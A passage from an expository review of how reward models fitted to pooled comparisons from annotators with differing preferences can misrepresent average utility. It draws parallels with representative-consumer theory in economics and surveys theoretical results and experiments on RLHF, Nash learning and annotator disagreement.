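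Hollender and Kraiczy prove that using a more flexible reward model doesn't solve this problem in general, because unanimity can also fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and for simple neural networks of any fixed width. In their example with polynomials, two thirds of the annotators care only about one feature and a third care only about another. Nobody wants less of either feature, yet the fitted reward falls as either one rises. The example needs more responses as the polynomial becomes more flexible, from 4 for a linear reward to 112 for a polynomial of degree 10. For any given set of responses, a flexible enough model can therefore avoid the problem by fitting each score almost separately. But such a model may be worse at scoring new responses, and scoring new responses is the reason for using features.

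Large groups of annotators are rarely unanimous, but Hollender and Kraiczy suggest that unanimity can still matter if written principles are treated as the voters. If one response is more helpful, more honest and less harmful than another, a reward model trained on judgements under those three principles should prefer it. They also show that, under suitable assumptions, linear rewards satisfy unanimity if the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly and the feature differences between responses all have the same size. Developers might get closer to these conditions by choosing or reweighting comparisons. Ge and colleagues instead designed a voting rule that always picks a linear reward consistent with unanimous preferences. It also agrees with the majority on every pair when some linear reward can, which the standard fit doesn't guarantee. However, their rule doesn't minimise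 a loss, so it is harder to use with existing training methods.

### What one comparison per person leaves out

A better way of fitting can't solve the chatbot's problem if each person makes only one comparison. Suppose that in a second population every user values the shorter answer at +0.104. It wins 52.6% of comparisons, as it does in the original population split 70% to 30%. The shorter answer is good for everyone in the second population but harmful on average in the original one, yet the data are the same however many people take part. An economist with market data faced the same difficulty with the two populations in the tariff example.

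Asking each person twice distinguishes these populations. If a person's two answers are independent, they match about 50% of the time in the second population and 70% in the first. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about the annotators, a broad class of estimators, including maximum likelihood, can't measure how much preferences vary between people. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) shows that many common measures of disagreement require people to choose among three options at a time.

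Two answers per person may still not reveal the average. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, worked out how many a developer needs. If someone picks a response with probability p, their utility for it, relative to the alternative, is the log of p / (1 − p), which equals an infinite sum:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = Σ_k [p^k − (1 − p)^k] / k, for k = 1, 2, 3, …

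With d answers from the same person, one can estimate the first d terms without bias, but not the rest. For the chatbot, the first term averaged over users is +0.05, and the first two add up to +0.08. The sum does not become negative, which is the right sign, until the eighth term. Developers using this method would therefore need to ask each user the same question eight times.

The terms shrink quickly as long as nobody's preferences are too extreme. The number of answers needed per person grows only with the logarithm of 1 / gap, where the gap is the difference in average utility between the two responses, and Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this rate. One of their methods stops at random and needs a fixed number of answers per person on average, though occasionally many more. Even a few answers can be hard to get in practice. They mention that 90,000 users of LM Arena,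 a website where people compare language models, had given fewer than three votes each by January 2024. People may also remember their first answer, in which case repeating the question adds nothing.

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) gives a more hopeful result. It assumes that utility is linear in known features, that everyone's vector of weights has the same magnitude, and that developers can find a pair of responses that differ in any given direction. One comparison per person is then enough to find the response with the highest average utility. The developers can choose a random direction for each person, record that direction if the person prefers to move along it and the opposite direction if not, and then average the records. Because the weight vectors all have the same magnitude, each person shifts the average equally strongly towards their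 own preferences. The average therefore points in the same direction as the population's mean preferences.

This doesn't contradict the chatbot example, because the assumption of equal lengths means nobody can care three times as much as anyone else overall. Even under these assumptions, one comparison per person shows nothing about how far people are from the average. If half the population wants long answers and half wants short ones, every comparison splits evenly, as it does if they disagree about politeness instead. A developer who wants to avoid responses that please some people and upset others needs to know which of these disagreements people have. Two comparisons per person are enough to recover the entire distribution of preferences, and so is one comparison in which people also say whether their preference is strong.

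### How much average utility can be lost

Since developers can't always find the response with the highest average utility, Gölz and colleagues asked how far below it they might end up. They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that a person who values two responses at u and v picks the first with probability σ(η(u − v)). The number η measures how consistently people choose what they prefer. The distortion of a method is the highest average utility that any model could achieve, divided by what the method achieves, in the worst possible population. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

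D = (η / 2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

when there are many responses. The proof uses a small minority who value one response at 1 and everything else at 0. Everyone else values that response at 0 and all others at some tiny amount. With η = 5 and a tiny amount of 0.01, every comparison splits evenly if the minority makes up 2.5% of the population. The minority's favourite then has an average utility of 0.025, compared with about 0.010 for the rest, but nothing in the data distinguishes it, so a developer can only guess.

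Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of the Bradley–Terry fit is at most D² when the penalty for drifting from the starting model is negligible.

| η | How often people pick a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee, D | Upper limit for Bradley–Terry, D² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

The true worst-case distortion of the Bradley–Terry fit may be lower than the last column shows, but for large η it is at least about η, which is twice the best possible. When people choose quite randomly, all methods do well, because the Bradley–Terry curve is nearly straight over the range that matters and win rates almost reveal average utility. Distortion grows as people choose more consistently, because the curve flattens and win rates reveal less about how strongly people feel.

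### Nash learning and majority cycles

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a model whose responses people prefer at least half the time, on average, to those of any other model, and it does so without scoring responses. One can think of this model as an unbeatable strategy in a game where two models compete to produce the response people prefer. For a fixed set of responses, the method is the same as an older voting rule called maximal lotteries.

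The proof of the guarantee is short. Gölz and colleagues first show that if x and y have average utilities U(x) and U(y), then x's win rate against y is at most

½ + η/4 · U(x) − (σ(η) − ½) · U(y)

The Nash model wins at least half the time against every other model, including the best model, the one with the highest average utility. So if x is the Nash model and y is the best model, the last two terms must add up to at least zero. The best model's average utility is therefore at most D = (η/4) / (σ(η) − ½) times the Nash model's.

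In the example with A, B and C, the Nash model always produces A, with or without C, because a majority prefers A to each of the others. As a result, 45% of people always get the response they like least, even though nobody ranks B last. Nash learning is guaranteed to limit the loss, but for the chatbot it still picks the same answer as the Bradley–Terry fit, the one that makes users worse off on average.

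Sometimes there is no response that a majority prefers to every other. Suppose three equal groups rank the responses A, B, C and B, C, A and C, A, B. Two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* points out that the score differences from A to B to C and back to A must add up to zero, but each win rate of two thirds requires a difference of ln 2. The Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts that every comparison splits evenly. Maura-Rivero and colleagues warn that a small accident in training could then make the model favour one of them. Nash learning produces each response a third of the time. If a reward model's features don't distinguish two of the responses, the cycle doesn't appear, so adding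 features can reveal conflicts that no set of scores can represent.

Nash learning has a larger advantage when the penalty for drifting keeps a model close to its starting point. Suppose η = 10 and there are three responses. Nearly everyone values them at 0.1, 0 and 1, but one person in 5,000 values them at 0, 1 and 0. The starting model almost never produces the third response, and the penalty keeps it that way, so training can only shift the model between the first two. The model should choose the first, which has an average utility of about 0.1, compared with 0.0002 for the second.

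But suppose annotators nearly always compare these two with the third response, and hardly ever with each other. Both lose to it almost every time. The second wins slightly more often than the first, because the few people who want it almost always choose it, so it gets the higher score. RLHF then trains the model to produce the second response, and average utility is about 500 times lower than it could have been. Nash learning would choose the first response, which wins 73% of direct comparisons with the second.

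Gölz and colleagues prove that in cases like this the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with η, while that of Nash learning never exceeds D. If developers correlate the two responses in each pair instead of drawing them independently, the distortion of RLHF has no limit, even for a fixed η. These examples depend on annotators comparing responses very different from those the starting model tends to produce. Gölz and colleagues don't know whether RLHF can do as badly when the compared responses come from the starting model.

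## Experiments and observations on reward models fitted to mixed groups

To measure the errors that the theorems predict, researchers need to know a population's true average preferences, which they can't learn from comparison data alone. Most have therefore built artificial populations whose preferences they know, as economists do with simulated economies.

### Two hundred digital twins

Aouad and colleagues built their population from digital twins, which are language models that answer as a particular person would. Each twin is based on one American's answers to about 500 interview questions. In earlier work, language models that had seen some of a person's answers predicted that person's other answers about 88% of the time. Aouad and colleagues selected 200 of these twins, along with 43,834 pairs of chatbot answers from a public dataset that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants.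 For every twin and pair, they gave GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, a summary of the person's interview and extracted the model's probability that this person would prefer the first chatbot answer.

The researchers used these probabilities as the ground truth. They described each answer by 2,880 numerical features from another language model, then found the weights on those features that best matched each persona's probabilities. The mean of the 200 sets of weights is the population's true average preference. They then simulated annotators who each compared five pairs, and fitted one reward in the standard way and another with their sign estimator, which counts how often a reward disagrees with the annotators. The results below are for 200,000 comparisons.

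| | Standard fit | Sign estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between the fitted weights and the true average | 63° | 41° |
| Pairs ranked differently from the true average | 12–13% | 8% |

At an angle of 0° the fitted reward would rank everything as the average does, and at 90° the two sets of weights would be unrelated. The 63° error is large, but it causes fewer disagreements than it would if answers differed equally in all 2,880 directions. In that case, the fitted reward and the average would disagree on 35% of pairs (63/180). The actual rate, in the second row, is about a third of that, so the standard fit must be fairly accurate in the directions in which real answers usually differ. The angle could matter more after training, if training pushes a language model towards answers unlike those that annotators compared.

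Some of the error in both columns comes from estimating so many weights with limited data. But when Aouad and colleagues exaggerated the differences between personas, the sign estimator's advantage grew, which suggests that heterogeneity causes much of the standard fit's error.

Aouad and colleagues also tried an algorithm that keeps track of who made each comparison, sorts annotators into groups and fits a separate reward to each group. Using two groups gave a better estimate of the average than one pooled reward, but using three or five did worse than using two. They suggest that the smaller groups had too little data, or that the algorithm settled on a poor solution. The sign estimator beat all of these versions without using annotators' identities.

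The main weakness of the experiment is that all 200 personas are the same language model given different summaries. The probabilities of two random personas differ by only about 10 percentage points on average. If real people differ more, the standard fit may do worse. The model could also exaggerate some differences. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that language models often give stereotyped or inconsistent answers when they adopt a viewpoint. The 12–13% result shows that pooling can cause a noticeable error even in a fairly uniform population, but it is not an estimate for real annotators.

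### Labels with two hidden purposes

Siththaranjan and colleagues ran an early test of their Borda theorem in 2023, using an artificial problem in which each response is a number between 0 and 1. Everyone values a response below 0.8 at its own number. From 0.8 upwards, half the people value it at twice its number and the other half at zero, so its average utility still equals its number. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda scores, as the theorem predicts, and departed from average utility. The Borda score rises to 0.9 as responses approach 0.8, then drops to 0.45. The response at 1 has the highest average utility, but its Borda score is only 0.55, the same as for the response at 0.45.

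Siththaranjan and colleagues' second experiment used real human judgements from another Anthropic dataset. For half of the comparisons, annotators had chosen the more helpful and honest response, and for the other half the less harmful one. A reward model fitted to all the comparisons doesn't receive the criterion behind each choice as an input. They tested such models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each prompt had a safe response, which the model should prefer, and a harmful one.

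| Labels used for fitting | Harmful response scores higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model loses only about four points of helpfulness accuracy, but it scores the harmful response higher nearly seven times as often as the model fitted to harmlessness alone. Harmful answers to jailbreaks tend to be helpful in the sense that they do what the prompt asks, and this can offset the harm in the pooled score.

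This evidence is about mixing two sets of instructions, and only indirectly about mixing people with different values. The Borda theorem covers both cases, but annotators rarely fall into two equal groups with sharply opposed standards, so ordinary differences in taste may well have a smaller effect.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proposed distributional preference learning, a way to detect such hidden factors. It fits a range of possible scores to each response instead of a single score, and a wide range indicates that something outside the model's inputs affects people's judgements. In one version, the responses accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the labels were only about helpfulness and 77% when they were only about harmlessness, but 53% when the researchers pooled the two.

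Developers can also use the ranges to make the reward more cautious. If they rank responses by the bottom 1% of each range, a response that is bad by either standard gets a low score. In the version where this worked best, the model preferred the harmful response for 13.4% of the prompts, with a helpfulness accuracy of 66.2%. This caution makes sense for harm, but for matters of taste it would mean avoiding anything that a minority strongly dislikes, which many users might not want.

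### A shared concern for safety

People with different goals may still agree on what is unsafe. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) proved that a single reward can capture what a varied crowd has in common if everyone's aversion to unsafe behaviour outweighs any difference in their goals. Everyone then prefers each safe option to each unsafe one, and an unrestricted fit never contradicts a unanimous preference.

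The reward may also learn things that people don't share. Suppose some people want a vehicle to go fast and others want it to go slowly, but everyone puts safety first. The table gives the Borda scores for the four options.

| Option | Equal groups | Ten slow-lovers for each fast-lover |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and slow | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Safe and fast | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Unsafe and slow | 0.17 | 0.30 |
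| Unsafe and fast | 0.17 | 0.03 |

With equal groups, the preferences about speed cancel out and only the concern for safety remains. If one group is larger, the reward still ranks both safe options first but also favors slowness, as the majority does. Lin and Brown proved that once one group supplies a large enough share of the data, the fitted ranking matches that group's completely.

They found the same pattern in simulated control tasks, where they generated the crowd's preferences from known rewards. In one task, most of the data came from users who wanted an agent to stand still, and the rest came from users who wanted it to run. All the users wanted it to avoid certain areas. When the majority supplied ten times as much data as the minority, the fitted reward was higher for safe behaviour than for unsafe behaviour, but it was too high for whatever the majority liked.

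Lin and Brown then added the fitted reward to the reward for a different task, which didn't include safety, and trained agents on the sum. They measured performance on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is an agent trained with the true safety rule. Across six environments, agents trained with equal weights on the two rewards averaged 0.82, while a similar method that learned from labels about safety alone averaged 1.04. The fitted reward kept the agents fairly safe, with 5% as many violations as agents that ignored safety. But when one group dominated the data, results worsened by at least 0.1 on average. Agents that relied heavily on the fitted reward stayed safe on every task but did well only on tasks that resembled the majority's goals.

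Their own method learns a set of behaviours from the crowd, each suited to a different inferred goal, rather than combining rewards. It then uses the new task's reward to choose among these behaviours. Because all of them are fairly safe, the agent can pursue a new goal without inheriting the majority's. The method averaged 0.92 to 0.93 with 2–3% of the violations, and dominance by one group hardly affected it.

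They also tried a small language task with one question, three kinds of answer and a crowd split 80 to 20. Their method never chose a harmful answer, while an agent trained only on the new task often did.

The simulated users agree about safety because Lin and Brown designed them to. Real annotators sometimes disagree about which answers are harmful, and when Lin and Brown flipped some labels at random, their method became less safe. The experiments therefore support pooling for standards that people share, as long as developers don't also treat the rest of the fitted reward as shared.

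### One model or several

A small set of rewards might represent a mixed group when a single reward can't. Halpern and colleagues looked for weighted sets that match how annotators split on each pair of responses. If 60% of annotators prefer one response to another, then rewards with 60% of the total weight should rank it higher. Their method fits one reward to the vote shares, fits a second to the errors that remain, and continues in this way. It requires several votes on each pair, but no record of who cast them.

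They tested it on four datasets, one of which uses scores from existing reward models in place of people. A single reward used only to rank responses implies that everyone prefers the higher-scoring one, so when people split 60–40, its prediction is off by 40 percentage points. Even the best possible ranking has such errors. On all four datasets, sets of two to four rewards matched the vote shares on new prompts more closely than any single ranking could, and the gains levelled off at about six rewards.

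This comparison is somewhat unfair to the standard method, because a Bradley–Terry model also predicts probabilities and can match a 60–40 split with a score difference of about 0.4. The set of rewards helps in later training, which favours whichever response scores higher. If a separate language model were trained on each reward, the models together would keep giving both kinds of answer. However, the set doesn't necessarily describe real groups of people, because many different populations produce the same vote shares.

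In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) give a practical reason to keep the number of rewards small. American regulators require makers of medical exoskeletons to validate their software, and a separate control program for every user would be very hard to validate. Their method sorts users into a fixed number of groups and fits a reward to each. In simulated walking and running tasks with few, noisy labels per user, the method served users better overall than either one shared program or a separate program for each user. Its advantage over separate programs fits what Aouad and colleagues found with their five groups. Dividing the data more finely reduces aggregation bias but leaves less data for each fit.

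Language models that stand in for survey respondents don't score responses as reward models do, but they raise the same question of whether one agent can represent a population. Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025), in *Prompts to Proxies*, call the search for a single such model the "representative-agent paradigm" and connect it to the problem in economics. They instead prompt a language model to play many different characters and weight the characters so that their combined answers match a real population's. On 14 waves of an American opinion survey, the mean squared error on questions they had held back was 0.014, compared with 0.025 and 0.029 for two other ways of creating characters. Those methods also used weighted sets of characters, so the figures don't measure how much accuracy a single agent would lose.

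Nguyen, Tschiatschek and Singla (2025), in *Prompt Optimization Across Multiple Agents for Representing Diverse Human Populations*, compared a single agent with groups of ten. They used 50 students' answers to 40 mathematics exercises, half of which they kept for testing. Each agent was a language model that had seen a few of the students' answers, and they compared each student with the most similar agent. When they ran one agent ten times, its pattern of right and wrong answers differed from the student's on 35–46% of the exercises, depending on which of six language models they used. Ten different agents chosen at random did little better, and no better with three of the six models. Ten agents chosen to cover the range of students reduced the error to 30–38%.

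Variety among the agents therefore achieves little by itself. Wang and colleagues found the same on a survey about science, where giving every character equal weight raised the error from 0.0087 to 0.0332. The agents have to match the mix of people in the population, which requires data about those people.

### How much annotators disagree

Real annotators often disagree. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) examined MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between chatbot answers, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. The two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of the comparisons, counting a tie as a separate verdict.

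Jha then looked at the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The experts and the crowdworkers still chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. These are the easier cases, so Jha treats the figure as a minimum. In a second dataset, MT-Bench, the people who had built the benchmark and the experts they had recruited chose opposite winners on 8.5% of comparable items.

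These disagreements mostly disappear in the overall win rates. Switching between expert and crowdworker judges changes the win rate of each of the six chatbots in MultiPref by less than three percentage points, so their order stays the same. Jha calculates that the switch would have an 86% chance of changing the order of ten chatbots and would almost certainly change the order of twenty. Reward models learn from individual pairs, so a stable ranking is little evidence of how much they depend on who the annotators were. Jha expects reward models to inherit the differences between the two groups, but tested only language models acting as judges. These agreed with the crowdworkers about four to seven percentage points more often than with the experts.

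Some disagreement arises because people are inconsistent in their own choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked 87 people to compare chatbot answers that made different use of stored information about them. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again and preferred the same answer in only 68% of 75 comparisons. We would expect roughly that rate if each person chose their favourite answer 80% of the time. Two people with identical tastes who were this inconsistent would also agree just 68% of the time. The sample is small and the task differs from MultiPref's, but much of the disagreement between MultiPref's experts could be this kind of noise.

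The amount of disagreement depends on the task. Halpern and colleagues report that the majority's choice received an average of 84% of the votes for summaries of Reddit posts, with seven or eight votes per pair, and 63% for MultiPref, with four votes per pair. If annotators had voted by tossing coins, the averages would have been about 65% for the summaries and 69% for MultiPref, because small groups rarely split evenly. MultiPref can fall below its coin-tossing figure because its annotators could also call a tie. So there was real agreement about the summaries, but there is little sign of a shared standard in the MultiPref votes.

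Clear criteria help annotators agree. Annotators for *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a set of 1,331 comparisons of legal answers, followed a detailed rubric and agreed about 80% of the time in a check of 5% of the pairs. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) suggests that answers containing computer code may be easier to compare than most, because missing features and syntax errors are easy to see.

Pooling is easiest to defend for tasks in which annotators are mostly trying to judge the same thing. If one annotator overlooks a bug in some code that four others notice, averaging reduces the effect of the mistake. Pooling is harder to defend for questions of tone, length, politics or how personal a chatbot should be, where the average depends on who the annotators are. A rubric helps annotators agree on whether an answer meets the criteria, but somebody still has to choose the criteria, and users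 may disagree with that choice.

### What developers do with disagreement

In published methods, developers often keep only the majority's choice on each pair before fitting, so a three-to-one split looks the same as a unanimous choice. Halpern and colleagues report that several prominent AI systems learned only from these majority labels.

Other developers discard contested pairs. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a project on reward models for text, images and other media, dropped 15% of its samples because annotators couldn't reach a consensus. The annotators were a small group of PhD students who worked from explicit written criteria. With a more varied group and vaguer instructions, the share would probably have been higher.

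*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of reward models from the company Skywork, gives a technical reason for avoiding conflicting preferences. In early experiments, models fitted to pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn irrelevant cues, such as the format of the text. This makes sense because if half the annotators reward a quality and the other half penalise it, that quality predicts nothing on average, and the model relies on other features that do predict preferences. Skywork's developers therefore wrote down what each preference was about and used those descriptions to avoid conflicting pairs.

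Filtering out contested pairs probably makes a reward model more accurate on clear cases. But in use, the model also has to score answers that people disagree about, using what it learned from uncontroversial pairs. Filtering also hides the problem from later researchers, who can't see what the developers removed. None of these steps reweights the annotators to resemble the people who will use the system.

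Another obstacle is that some datasets do not identify individual raters. Jha could not use HelpSteer2, a well-known dataset, because it provides only combined scores. Nguyen and colleagues invented 100 annotators for one test because they could not find a suitable dataset with individual annotations. PRISM, which recorded the views of participants from many countries, assigns each conversation to one person, so no two people judge the same answers.

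### Changing the population after fitting

In the most informative economic simulations, researchers fitted a representative household under one policy and then checked its predictions under another. There are few similar studies of reward models. Lin and Brown come closest, since they fitted a reward to one set of goals and used it for other goals, but their group stayed the same.

Wang and colleagues used characters created to match Americans to reproduce answers from Hong Kong, after recalculating the characters' weights from Hong Kong's own answers. The American characters were more accurate overall than characters made for Hong Kong, although the Hong Kong characters more often did better on questions where the two places differ most. The test shows that the American characters were reusable, but because the weights were recalculated, it doesn't show how far off the American weights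 would have been.

A direct test with digital twins would be fairly inexpensive. Researchers could fit a reward to simulated annotators of whom 80% come from one group of personas, then change the share to 50% without changing any persona's preferences. They know each persona's utilities, so they could calculate the new average exactly and count how many pairs of responses the old reward now ranks wrongly. They could also keep the annotators fixed and change the responses, for example by adding answers from a newer language model. In theory, adding one response can reverse the fitted ranking of two others, but nobody knows how often that happens with real answers.

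## Where the comparison between economies and reward models holds and where it fails

Reward models and representative consumers both describe many people with one set of preferences, and they go wrong for related mathematical reasons. But some lessons from economics carry over better than others, because annotators have no budgets and developers can respond to disagreement in ways that governments can't.

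| Lesson from economics | Counterpart in reward models | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| One consumer matches total demand only under special conditions | One reward matches pooled win rates only under special conditions | Yes, and the guaranteed case is narrower |
| A perfect fit can still mismeasure welfare | A perfect fit can still get the sign of average utility wrong | Yes |
| The fitted agent may reject what everyone prefers | A restricted reward model may do the same | Yes, but for a different reason, and the limits on the error don't apply |
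| The fitted agent changes when income moves between people | The fitted reward changes when the mix of annotators changes | Yes in theory, but few researchers have measured it |
| Totals can't show whether the theory of the individual is wrong | Pooled choices can't separate disagreement from inconsistency | Only if developers lack repeated choices by the same person |
| Individual errors partly cancel in totals | Annotators' mistakes partly cancel in pooled labels | Yes, if annotators share a standard |

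### When pooling is harmless

Suppose person i gives response y to prompt x a score of r_i(x, y) and chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula. A single reward r reproduces the pooled data exactly if, for every prompt and every pair of responses,

mean over i of σ(r_i(x, y) − r_i(x, y′)) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

This is certain to hold if people's scores differ only by a constant for each prompt, so that r_i(x, y) = r(x, y) + c_i(x). One annotator may like every response and another may like none, but the constants cancel when we compare the same annotator's scores for two responses to a prompt. The fitted reward then also ranks responses by average utility.

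The constants c_i(x) resemble the intercepts in Gorman's Engel curves, which can also differ freely between people. But Gorman's intercepts affect what people buy, so two people with the same income can spend different amounts on food. The constants never affect a choice, so annotators who differ only in their constants choose every response with the same probability. The condition for reward models is therefore stricter than Gorman's, because it allows no differences in how people choose.

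Other populations can satisfy the equation by coincidence. With two responses, there is always a score gap that fits the win rate. With three, there are three win rates to match but only two independent gaps. Suppose half the annotators score A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0, and the other half are indifferent. A beats B 61.6% of the time, and B beats C equally often, so each pair requires a gap of 0.47. The gap between A and C should therefore be 0.94, but A beats C only 69% of the time, which requires a gap of 0.80. No single reward fits all three win rates, even though no annotators disagree about which response is best.

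*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the general condition for a reward to exist: the score gaps implied by the win rates must add up to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. Majority cycles break this condition. If annotators compare every pair of n responses, there are (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 independent loops, which is 1 for three responses and 1,711 for 60. Jerison's symmetry condition requires the same numbers of equalities for three and 60 goods. The numbers match because a utility function exists only under the same kind of condition, namely that the compensation for a series of price changes adds up to zero when prices return to where they started.

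When the condition fails, developers usually fit a reward anyway. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that they get the closest available reward, with the error on each pair weighted by how often annotators compared it. More data doesn't remove the error. In one simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted win rates were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when a single reward could fit the true preferences and 6.6 points when none could.

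A perfect fit doesn't guarantee that the reward measures welfare. The chatbot's fitted score, for example, reproduces the win rate exactly but has the opposite sign to average utility. Economists would call it a positive representative but not a normative one. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* describes another way this can happen. If inattentive annotators tend to pick familiar formats or concise answers, a single reward can fit this habit perfectly, but it may rank a familiar answer above one that the annotators would have preferred on reflection.

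### Straight lines and curves

Gorman's condition and the condition for pooled rewards both come from the fact that if a function is a straight line, its average value over several people equals its value at their average. If people with income y spend 10 + 0.4y on food, someone with an income of 50 spends 30 and someone with an income of 150 spends 70. Their average spending is 50, which is also what someone with their average income of 100 spends. This equality generally doesn't hold for a curved function.

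The Bradley–Terry curve is S-shaped. If we replaced it with the straight line ½ + d/4, where d is the difference between a person's scores, the pooled win rate would be ½ plus a quarter of the average difference, and developers could read average utility directly from it. Halpern and colleagues point out that any curved link generally makes this impossible, even for two responses. But a straight line can't describe strong preferences. A chatbot user with d = −3 would choose the shorter answer with a probability of −25%. Gorman's straight Engel curves fail similarly at low incomes, where they imply negative purchases.

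The S-shaped curve is nearly straight in the middle, so pooling does little harm when preferences are mild. Suppose all the chatbot's users felt half as strongly, with 70% valuing the shorter answer at +0.5 and 30% at −1.5. The shorter answer would win 49% of comparisons, giving it a fitted score of about −0.04. The average preference is −0.1, so the score has the right sign but is too close to zero. Averaging worked well in Krusell and Smith's economy for a similar reason, since most households' saving was close to a straight line in their wealth.

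Symmetric differences between people also help, even when preferences are strong, because the majority then favours the response with higher average utility. Aouad and colleagues built their sign estimator on this fact. If two responses have the same average utility, every person who leans towards the first has a counterpart who leans equally towards the second, so each is chosen half the time. If the first response's average then rises and people's deviations from the average stay the same, everyone becomes more likely to choose it.

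If the reward has to be a weighted sum of features, the standard fit can miss users' average weights even when their individual weights are symmetric around that average. Suppose half the users give detail a weight of 2 and humour a weight of −1, while the other half ignore detail and give humour a weight of 1. The average weights are 1 for detail and 0 for humour, and the two groups lie symmetrically on either side. But the first group has stronger preferences overall, so the logistic curve gives it less influence than a simple average would. If differences between responses follow the same normal distribution for both features, with a standard deviation of 1, the fitted weight on humour is about 23% of the weight on detail, instead of 0.

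This can reverse a ranking. An answer with one more unit of humour and 0.1 fewer units of detail is slightly worse on average and wins only 48% of comparisons, but the fitted reward ranks it higher. Aouad and colleagues show that the standard fit would find the right direction if likes and dislikes of humour balanced among people who value detail equally. As in Hildenbrand's theorem on the law of demand, the regularity comes from how people differ.

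### Rejecting what everyone prefers

Jerison's representative consumer can fit the group's total demand perfectly and still have preferences that conflict with everyone's, because of how the group divides its income. A reward model's rankings can also conflict with everyone's, but because the restricted form of its reward function keeps it from fitting every comparison.

A more flexible reward model can therefore avoid the problem for a given set of responses, but a more flexible utility function can't fix Jerison's example, because the fit is already perfect.

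Jerison's limits on the size of the disagreement don't apply to reward models either. Those limits depend on what people could have afforded before a change, and annotators don't pay for the responses they choose.

The disagreement can grow when a reward model scores new responses. In the earlier example, a fitted reward of about 0.27 times length gave the wrong order for two near-copies, but their scores differed by less than 0.001. Suppose the language model can also produce a response with length −1 and politeness 2. Everyone would prefer it to response c, which has 0 for both features, but the reward model scores it 0.27 points lower than c. If the two responses were equally likely before training, then at a tilt strength of 10 the trained model would produce c about 15 times as often as the new response.

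### Changing the users, the comparisons or the model

Economists worry that a representative consumer fitted under one policy will fail under another. Halpern and colleagues note that a reward model has to generalise to new responses, to new prompts, and from the annotators to a wider population of users.

A new population of users is the closest counterpart to a transfer of income, because both can change the group's average without changing anyone's preferences. The problem may be easier to solve for reward models. If developers have a separate reward for each group, they can recalculate the average for any new mix of groups, as long as each group's preferences stay the same. Reweighting the old choices would not have been enough in Chang and colleagues' economy, because each household also changed its work and saving in response to the new policy.

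People's preferences may change, though, if they use a model a lot. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) cites a study by Abdulhai and colleagues in which extensive use of language models increased the number of essays that stayed neutral on contested questions by nearly 70%. People can write neutral essays without having neutral views. But if models do change what people want, developers face a version of Lucas's problem, since the preferences they fitted the reward to will change after the model's release.

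Demand theory has no exact counterpart to a change in the set of comparisons. If a group has a representative consumer, an economist with enough data will find the same one whichever prices the data cover, but a pooled reward can change with the pairs people compare. Pukdee and colleagues fitted reward models to 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them all on comparisons from one of the four. The model fitted to that dataset was right 82% of the time, while the two fitted to datasets with many comparisons about safety were right 74% and 75% of the time. This shows that performance on one set of comparisons is a poor guide to performance on another. The gap of seven or eight points doesn't measure aggregation bias, because the datasets differ in topic as well as in who made the choices, and another reward model supplied the test labels.

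Training a language model against the reward amplifies the reward's errors. If the shorter and longer answers start out equally likely, a tilt strength of 10 makes the shorter one nearly three times as common as the longer one under the chatbot's fitted score, but about one seventh as common under the true average. Training also favours responses whose scores are too high by chance. Suppose the scores of equally good responses contain independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. On average, the highest score among five responses will be about 0.35 too high, and the highest among 1,000 will be about 1 point too high. An economist who uses a representative household to compare five tax policies is choosing from five scores, while a developer who trains a model to search for high scores is closer to choosing from 1,000.

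### Budgets, weights and records

Prices and incomes cause many of the problems with representative consumers, but they also provide useful information. Economists can ask how much money would compensate someone for a price rise, which gives at least a rough measure of how much the person cares. A single comparison between two responses shows only which one the annotator prefers. Halpern and colleagues mention research suggesting that the time an annotator takes to choose gives some indication of how strongly they prefer it, but most datasets leave this information out.

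The two kinds of model also weight people differently. A household with nine times the income of another counts nine times as much in total demand, which is correct for a forecast because it buys more. In a pooled reward, an annotator who makes 900 out of 1,000 comparisons has about 90% of the influence. This weight is unjustified, because the annotator won't be 90% of the users, and it isn't a sensible measure of welfare either. Developers who know who made each comparison can correct this by giving each person's comparisons the same total weight. People with strong preferences would still count for less than their utilities imply, because of the curve.

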